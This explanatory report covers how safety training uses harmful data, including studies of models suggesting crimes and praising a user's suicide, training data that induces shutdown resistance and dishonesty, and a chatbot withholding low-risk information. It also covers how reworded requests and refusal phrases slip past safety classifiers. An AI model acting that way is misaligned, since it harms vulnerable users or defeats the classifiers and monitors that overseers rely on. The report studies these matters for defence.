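Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, started with 647 harmful requests from public tests and used a language model to rewrite each one into three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google, answered far more of the indirect versions, which were also the ones the classifiers flagged far less often.

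Karne then retrained a classifier called Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. The important measure was recall, here the share of harmful indirect requests that the classifier caught out of those the chatbot would answer. Karne also counted false alarms on harmless requests with indirect wording.

| Data used to retrain the classifier | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
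|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

The rise from 42% to 98% came from rewording the same 450 requests, without adding new harmful subjects. But the classifier had also learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged about one in six harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles removed nearly all of those false alarms but lowered recall by 9 percentage points.

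Karne added 1,350 near-matches, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to training data that had the harmful requests in their original wording. The near-matches came from a public over-refusal test. Surprisingly, the classifier's recall, the share of harmful requests it caught, fell to under 4%. Most of the near-matches were indirect, so the classifier seems to have learned that indirect requests are safe. Near-matches help only if they don't teach the classifier a new false pattern like this one.

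The model that wrote the study's reworded requests refused to handle the most sensitive categories, so Karne left them out. Rewording by machine may reduce the need for people to write harmful requests, but here it failed for the worst material. The study was also limited to single-message requests in English.

Classifiers that check a chatbot's answers have a related weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, the collection used to train the WildGuard classifier. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". But an answer can include a refusal phrase and still give harmful help. A classifier trained without such answers may label one harmless because it contains the phrase.

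The classifier WildGuard often changed its verdict from harmful to harmless when a harmful answer also contained a refusal phrase. At least one of three such phrases changed the verdict on 38% of the harmful test answers, while unrelated or neutral sentences did so on fewer than 1%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data, showed the same weakness to a lesser degree.

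Two classifiers trained on a newer version of Aegis were much less affected, at about 5%. Its developers had added 5,200 safe answers written by a model, including refusals, explanations of the danger and offers of other help. The comparison doesn't prove that these answers made the difference, because the classifiers differed in other ways, but it fits the pattern.

The case for training on harmful data is stronger for classifiers than for chatbots. A classifier that checks answers needs examples of harmful responses as well as harmful prompts, including responses that partly refuse and partly comply, and a person or a model has to produce them. Even so, developers could make much better use of the requests they already have by varying the wording and balancing the harmless examples.

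### Testing

The need for these requests is hardest to dispute in testing, because the only direct way to find out whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request is to give it one. An and colleagues removed harmful requests from training but still needed four collections of unsafe prompts to test their method. Test requests have to stay out of training, so developers need a separate supply.

That supply can be fairly small. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 450 prompts in XSTest themselves, with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. Bianchi and colleagues had an OpenAI model draft 100 malicious instructions, then checked and edited them. Reading the answers can take more work than writing the prompts. Two people judged each model's response to every XSTest prompt and discussed every disagreement.

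A small test can also mislead if its requests are too similar. When Karne used only the bluntest wording, three of the four classifiers that read a request's text caught at least 94% of the harmful requests. With indirect wording, the same three caught between 15% and 54%.

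## How can a model train on harmful requests without learning to cause harm?

A chatbot learns to produce the answers that its training rewards. Developers can therefore train it on a violent request without teaching it violence, as long as they reward a safe answer. They can even include a harmful answer if the training marks it as the worse of two answers. Rewarding the harmful answer is dangerous. In several experiments, chatbots trained to give bad answers on one subject began to suggest crimes in unrelated conversations.

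### Learning the answer and not the request

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts an example answer one token at a time. The training software measures the error in each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss for a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance.

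Developers usually count the loss only on the answer. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, does this by default when the data comes as separate prompts and answers. According to the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), the Korean company NAVER also counted the loss only on the assistant's turns when training its chatbot.

In the earlier example of the noisy neighbour, the software scores the model's guesses at the words in the polite letter, but not at the words in the user's request. The request is still part of the model's input, so the model learns to answer similar requests in a similar way.

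One exception is pretraining, where the loss covers all the text, whoever wrote it. Another is a format in Hugging Face's software that stores a whole conversation together. With that format, the loss includes the user's messages unless the developer switches on a setting to leave them out.

Some researchers deliberately include the prompt in the training loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* that this improved models most when the instructions were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) gave the prompt a small weight instead of none, which helped on some tests when the training answers were short. They noted that OpenAI had recently removed the option to set this weight from its fine-tuning service. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tested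 different weights on five models and concluded in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that the usual answer-only loss is often not the best choice.

A newer exception is the diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. During fine-tuning, the model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) fills in hidden words from the prompt as well as the answer.

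These researchers were mainly trying to improve general performance. A model trained to predict harmful requests would probably get better at writing them, but the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's should limit how much this affects its answers.

Leaving out the prompt does not stop the model from learning from a bad answer. If the example answer to the neighbour request were a threatening note, supervised fine-tuning would train the model to write threatening notes, so developers filter example answers carefully.

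### Learning from the worse answer

A preference model, which scores answers, can learn from a harmful answer that would be dangerous to imitate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard loss for training one on a ranked pair:

loss = −log(sigmoid(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which here is the model's estimate of the chance that a judge would prefer the better answer. Suppose the model scores a polite note to the neighbour at 1.2 and a threatening one at −0.8. The difference is 2.0, the sigmoid of 2.0 is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the model swaps those scores, the loss is about 2.13.

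| Polite note | Threatening note | Difference | Estimated chance that a judge prefers the polite note | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 1.2 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

In the first row the model already ranks the notes correctly, so training changes it only slightly. In the last row it ranks them in the wrong order, so the formula pushes the two scores apart about seven times as hard.

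The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.2 and 9.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and −0.8. A preference model therefore can't learn from the polite note alone, because training requires a worse answer for comparison. Comparing the note with a threat teaches the model that threats should score badly, while comparing it with a merely clumsy answer teaches it about style.

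The preference model only scores answers, so it never sends anyone a threat. When NAVER used such scores in reinforcement learning, it also penalised its chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This common precaution helps keep a chatbot from learning to give odd answers that the preference model overrates. Direct preference optimisation skips the preference model, so the threatening note enters the chatbot's training, but the loss makes that note less likely relative to the polite one.

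*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) provides early evidence for training with rankings. It compared models at Anthropic that learned by imitating good examples with models that learned by ranking. The ranking models did much better and often gained more from being larger. The comparison was about training methods in general, so it supports training on worse answers more than it supports training on harmful ones.

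### Anthropic's red-team experiment

Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). They made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. Bianchi and colleagues later drew on this collection for their safety examples.

Each worker talked with the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic a pair of answers ranked by harmfulness. The team deliberately left the workers to decide what "harmful" meant. It also warned them about upsetting content.

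To improve the chatbot, the team asked workers to pick its more harmful answers and used those as rejected examples, training the preference model to predict which answers the workers had found less harmful. The team also trained the model on separate comparisons of helpfulness, because a chatbot can be harmless just by refusing to help. With the labels reversed, the same data could train a chatbot to do harm, a risk that Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged when they published the data.

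The team then compared four kinds of chatbot in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first was a plain language model that was given one sample conversation. The second was given 14 conversations that showed good behaviour. The third wrote 16 answers at a time and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful, a method called rejection sampling. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's scores as the reward.

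The reinforcement-learning models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three kinds showed no clear trend. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, although the largest reinforcement-learning model matched them on the preference model's score. But the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers, a problem related to over-refusal.

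The trend with size is weaker evidence than it seems because it appears in the preference model's scores, which the reinforcement-learning models were trained to maximise. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. Even the safer kinds of chatbot produced many harmful answers.

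### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to avoid that kind of evasiveness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) contrasts it with refusal training, in which a model learns to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse.

OpenAI gives the example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the one that read like an engineering question but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The details would have been equally dangerous in either answer. OpenAI calls such requests "dual-use" because they could serve innocent or harmful purposes.

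Safe-completion training judges the answer rather than the request. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the safety policy for that subject, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model can answer fully, give general help that stays within the policy, or decline with a reason and a safe alternative. Another model discards unsafe answers. The chatbot then trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer without the policy text, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

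In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each answer for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. OpenAI multiplies the two scores to get the reward. An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it offers a good alternative. Here is how the formula works with some invented scores for a request for dangerous details:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
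|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General help with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If OpenAI averaged the scores, the full instructions would still earn 0.45. Because it multiplies them, a seriously unsafe answer earns zero, however helpful it is. But the formula can also reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a bare refusal, as it does here, so what the model learns depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline cases.

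OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. In the first pair, only the type of safety training differed. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in their data, design and general ability, so the first pair is better evidence about the method.

The team tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had a model grade the answers. In the matched pair of models, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

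In the matched pair, helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is partly because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale. Someone who thinks a flat refusal is the right response to a malicious request would not consider the higher score much of an improvement.

Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment.

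| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

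In the matched pair, the safe-completion model did worse only on malicious requests about illicit wrongdoing, where it gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates slightly unsafe answers.

On the whole, this is good evidence that a chatbot can become more useful without becoming less safe, although it comes from the company that developed the method. It is a poor guide to conversations about suicide because the results cover illicit behaviour, erotica, hate and sensitive information but have no separate category for self-harm.

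OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra still describes models that reason about safety policies before they reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that other researchers have also moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to make refusals more constructive without weakening them.

### When bad answers spread

All these methods depend on rewarding the right answer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested the effect of training on wrong answers by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

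Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice and teaching, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had a model write 6,000 ordinary questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

Training on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

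The good and bad versions of the training data in this experiment had the same harmless questions and differed only in the answers. This strongly supports the idea that a chatbot's behaviour depends much more on the answers it learns to give than on how unpleasant the requests are.

OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when the team used reinforcement learning to reward it for inaccurate answers, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In their written reasoning, some of these models described themselves as a different character from ChatGPT, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

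This fits the team's explanation that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including unpleasant ones. The model can predict bad advice more easily when it writes as an unpleasant character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

To test this, the team looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text by morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o became misaligned when the team artificially strengthened this pattern, and the misaligned versions behaved better when they weakened it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models and connected them to web documents about villains and domination.

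Wang and colleagues also found that a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI keeps for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. To make this version, OpenAI removed refusals from the training data and rewarded the model for answering every request. Nobody had trained it to recommend suicide, and the team thinks this was probably a side effect of training it never to refuse. Further fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the problem worse.

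### How often does it happen?

Later studies confirm the effect but disagree about how common it is. In the largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on flawed code and collected more than a million responses. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

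In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A model trained on sound code described ending the friendship, but the same model trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

The effect of training on bad answers depends on their type. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that flawed code had only an inconsistent effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a later Llama model of that size on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

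Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data, reports no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. It also warns against relying on a single misalignment rate, because that rate can be low even when one behaviour has changed a lot. Deception increased more consistently than most other behaviours.

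Ordinary data seems to offer some protection. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on a mix of half ordinary conversation and half bad advice about health, money or extreme sports. Only one model became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. But even a small share of bad data may be too much. In OpenAI's experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas for code it took 75%. The "toxic persona" pattern strengthened with only 5% bad data, a level at which the team's tests detected no bad behaviour.

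Developers can also stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Repairing a misaligned model can be quick too. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on 120 examples of sound code, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the resulting model remained more likely to write flawed code.

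Such repairs may be incomplete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported a repair that seemed almost immediate, but found that the speed came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but particular prompts, some of them entirely harmless, could still trigger it.

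These experiments are artificial, since no developer would knowingly fill a training set with bad advice. But developers do handle harmful answers when they build safety data, and a reversed label or a weak filter could cause training to reward some of those answers. The experiments suggest that such mistakes could worsen a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the bad answers.

Bad answers can also be hard to spot. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. It produced 6,575 small datasets, each encouraging one of eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of such data predicted its effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50%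 for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for such data, so the number of datasets is weak evidence of how often it turns up by accident. But this has happened at least once. Only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 did Anthropic discover that a dataset about business skills had made the model more dishonest. A developer who removed every violent or suicidal prompt from the training data would still have to test the finished chatbot on those subjects.

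## What data teaches a chatbot to respond to someone who mentions suicide?

Developers train chatbots with conversations about suicide and self-harm, written guides to good and bad answers, and example answers that clinicians write or rate. A chatbot should refuse to explain a method of suicide, but examples of refusal aren't enough to train it. People who tell it they want to die are usually expressing distress, which a refusal doesn't address.

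There is good evidence that clinicians' guidance improves chatbots' answers to people who mention suicide, at least when the guidance is included in the prompt. There is less evidence on how well models apply the guidance after being trained on it, and much of that evidence comes from companies testing their own products.

### Why a refusal can fail

A person who discloses suicidal thoughts may need the chatbot to acknowledge what they said, ask whether they are in immediate danger and help them reach another person, such as a crisis counsellor or a friend. If they ask about a method, the chatbot should decline that request but continue the conversation. Giving only a helpline number may not be enough, because it can fail to acknowledge what the person said.

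OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers people in the US to the 988 crisis line, people in the UK to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory of helplines.

Some models still refuse to engage with people who mention suicide. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, nearly half of them from a Reddit support forum. It counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright, only sent the person elsewhere, or ignored the specifics of the post. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on which collection they came from, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% to 19%. Most of the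 others almost never refused.

The team also looked for the source of these refusals inside the models. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests unrelated to suicide. The pattern that distinguished the two helped predict which suicidal disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, both models refused less but usually gave riskier answers.

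This suggests that learning to refuse other kinds of requests can affect how a model treats someone looking for support, though Goel and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the models mistake distress for a harmful request. A safety dataset with many refusals and few supportive answers might therefore make the problem worse.

The chatbot also has to recognise the disclosure. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) built simple detectors that read the internal activity of four small models. On posts from X, the detectors often missed self-harm when the writer used figurative language. They also wrongly flagged posts by mental health advocates and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The detectors did much better on a second collection with cleaner labels and less figurative language, so a developer who tested only on that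 collection would overestimate how well they work.

### Written guides and 170 clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) explains how the company prepared an update to GPT-5. OpenAI first defined the kinds of harm it was worried about and measured them using test conversations, user research and real use. It then reviewed its definitions with outside experts, trained the model and measured the harms again.

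The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and the answers it did and didn't want. It used them to teach the model and to track the model's performance.

OpenAI had help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, while others analysed its models' answers, rated their safety or gave general advice. OpenAI didn't say how many responses the clinicians wrote or how it divided their work between training and testing.

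A small share of ChatGPT's many users need these answers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in how it measures them could change these estimates substantially.

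OpenAI reported several improvements in how the updated GPT-5 handled suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Who judged the answers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Compliant answers rose from 77% to 91% |
| 630 answers in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired answers |
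| Recent real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer answers that fell short |

"Compliant" here means that an answer matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, not that it met a legal or medical standard or that a real person was safer afterwards. Automated graders, not clinicians, produced the 77% and 91% figures.

The failure rate on these deliberately difficult tests fell from 23% to 9%, an improvement large enough to take seriously. But OpenAI wrote the definition of a good answer, trained the model towards it and scored the model against it, so the score won't show whether the definition leaves out something that matters to a suicidal person.

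The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this. The clinicians reviewed the answers themselves and also found a substantial improvement, although they were working with OpenAI. They compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the previous GPT-5, so their 52% figure doesn't directly confirm the rise from 77% to 91%.

The clinicians also disagreed fairly often. Across the three mental health subjects OpenAI studied, they agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because a model trained on one clinician's preferred answers may learn to give answers that another clinician would reject.

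### Risk that builds up over time

A training example with one message and one good answer doesn't prepare a model for a conversation that lasts for hours. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

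For the October update, OpenAI built a new set of long test conversations based on real situations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training for requests that seem ordinary but can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT would consider those signs when interpreting a later request.

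Sometimes the warning signs are in an earlier conversation, so a model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these notes in later conversations, as well as to respond to what the user has just written. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

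OpenAI reported the following improvements in safe responses on its internal tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, which makes these percentages hard to interpret. If "improved by 50%" is a relative change, the share of safe answers could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

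The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger. OpenAI also tested everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

### Does clinicians' guidance make answers safer?

Goel and colleagues tested each model on the same posts in four ways: alone, with labels describing signs of suicide risk or self-harm, with guidance the team had developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the guidance.

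The guidance had three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model was to reply briefly, acknowledge the person's distress, check on their safety and direct them to emergency or crisis support and to someone they trusted. It was not to attempt counselling. At the lowest level, the model was to help with what the person had asked and not bring up suicide unnecessarily.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked each answer for 29 possible faults without knowing which model had written it or what instructions that model had received. The faults included ignoring the disclosure, expressing stigma, giving false information and agreeing uncritically with harmful beliefs. The researchers called an answer risky if it had at least one fault. For four of the eight models, the results on the Reddit posts were as follows, with the share of risky answers first and the share of refusals in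 brackets:

| Model | Post alone | With labels | With guidance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% (13%) | 72% (1%) | 3% (1%) | 3% (0%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% (22%) | 59% (19%) | 5% (11%) | 3% (1%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% (1%) | 64% (0%) | 3% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% (0%) | 19% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 2% (0%) |

The labels almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but a larger share of its answers were risky. A model can evidently recognise that someone is at risk and still respond badly. On the posts from X, the labels made Gemma less likely to overlook the person's distress but much more likely to give inaccurate information, such as unsuitable sources of support.

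The guidance worked far better. It significantly reduced risky answers in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection when used alone, and in all 24 when used with the labels. The models that had refused most often also refused less.

This is strong evidence that clear instructions can change an answer, but the size of the effect is less certain. A brief reply that follows a set structure has fewer opportunities to contain one of the 29 faults, so it may avoid them all without being much comfort to the person reading it. The researchers checked their measures with clinicians, but they didn't ask people in distress whether the answers helped or track what happened to them. They also used single posts, so the results don't cover the long conversations in which OpenAI's safeguards had weakened.

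More importantly, Goel and colleagues put the guidance in the models' prompts rather than training a model on it. A developer could plausibly do that training by having a model write answers with the guidance in its prompt, then training the chatbot on those answers with the guidance removed, much as OpenAI does for safe completions. The experiment suggests that those answers could be good examples, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on them would still follow the guidance after a hundred messages.

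### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The model behind Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, was trained on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then on experts' annotations. A separate safety classifier, trained on real use rather than invented examples, monitors what users write and can display a banner with crisis resources.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the company was largely auditing its own product.

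The team had a language model read each conversation four times and flag possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 conversations, of which Ash's classifier had caught 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations, even though its classifier had missed them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

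The paper presents this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the classifier had missed a confirmed case, Ash also failed to give resources 3.75% of the time. This is still a good result, but about ten times the rate the paper presents.

The first reading could also have missed cases, so clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the earlier verdicts. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that missed cases probably make up less than 0.5% of all conversations, but in the great majority of those conversations nobody was at risk. Six cases are too few to show how reliably Ash responds to people who are at risk. By the method the paper uses elsewhere,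 a perfect score on six cases is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

The audit's main advantage is that it used language from real people. One user invented a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages in that code, but the chatbot used the earlier conversation to interpret them and offered crisis resources. A test of explicit statements would not have included this case.

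The audit mostly measured whether Ash supplied crisis resources, which is only part of a good answer. It also covered only users who agreed to share their data for research. These users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product.

The team also compared Ash with six general-purpose models on tests that other groups had written. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, an automated grader judged 0.4% of Ash's answers harmful. The figures were 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2.

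OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after its October work with clinicians, so the 91% compliance it reported for GPT-5 didn't guarantee that its later models would do well on outside tests. The results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used the models without ChatGPT's extra safeguards and defined a bad answer differently. On two other tests, all the models they compared scored close to 100%.

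Ash's caution can also keep people from getting useful information. It directly answered four very low-risk questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year, about 5% of the time, while all three GPT-5 models always did. When asked for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25% of attempts, compared with 84% to 100% for the GPT-5 models. A therapist might ask why someone wants to know, but a worried parent may just need the information. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could reflect either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

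### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint in October, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules before his death by replacing an instruction to refuse with one to stay in the conversation.

OpenAI's written guidance did change over this period:

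| Date | What the guidance asked of the model |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Help the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; don't change the subject or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Never encourage or enable self-harm; help the user feel heard, direct them to support and don't quit the conversation |
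| October 2025 | Also pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk |

The family also objected because the February 2025 version put suicide under guidance on taking care in risky situations instead of in the list of content the model must not produce.

The table supports the claim that OpenAI moved away from a simple refusal. It is less clear that this change weakened the rules. The 2022 rule concerned harmful content and was poorly suited to someone disclosing distress. OpenAI also says it had trained its models to respond supportively since early 2023, more than a year before the May 2024 rules. If so, at least some of the change in training came before the change in the published rules.

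A chatbot can stay in the conversation while refusing to provide a suicide method, and the experiment by Goel and colleagues gives some support for doing both. But instructing a chatbot not to end the conversation is risky if its safeguards weaken over time, because a longer exchange gives it more opportunities to say something dangerous. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the Raine family's allegations include failures to disengage.

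Another lawsuit illustrates the risk of a chatbot continuing the conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and that ChatGPT replied with praise and a farewell. None of the rules in the table would have allowed that answer, so a case like this concerns both what the rules said and whether the training worked.

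OpenAI filed its reply to the Raine family in November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

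If that count is right, the training to suggest outside help was working in many of his conversations. The count doesn't show whether the other answers were safe. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could give someone a helpline number and later give an answer that broke the company's rules.

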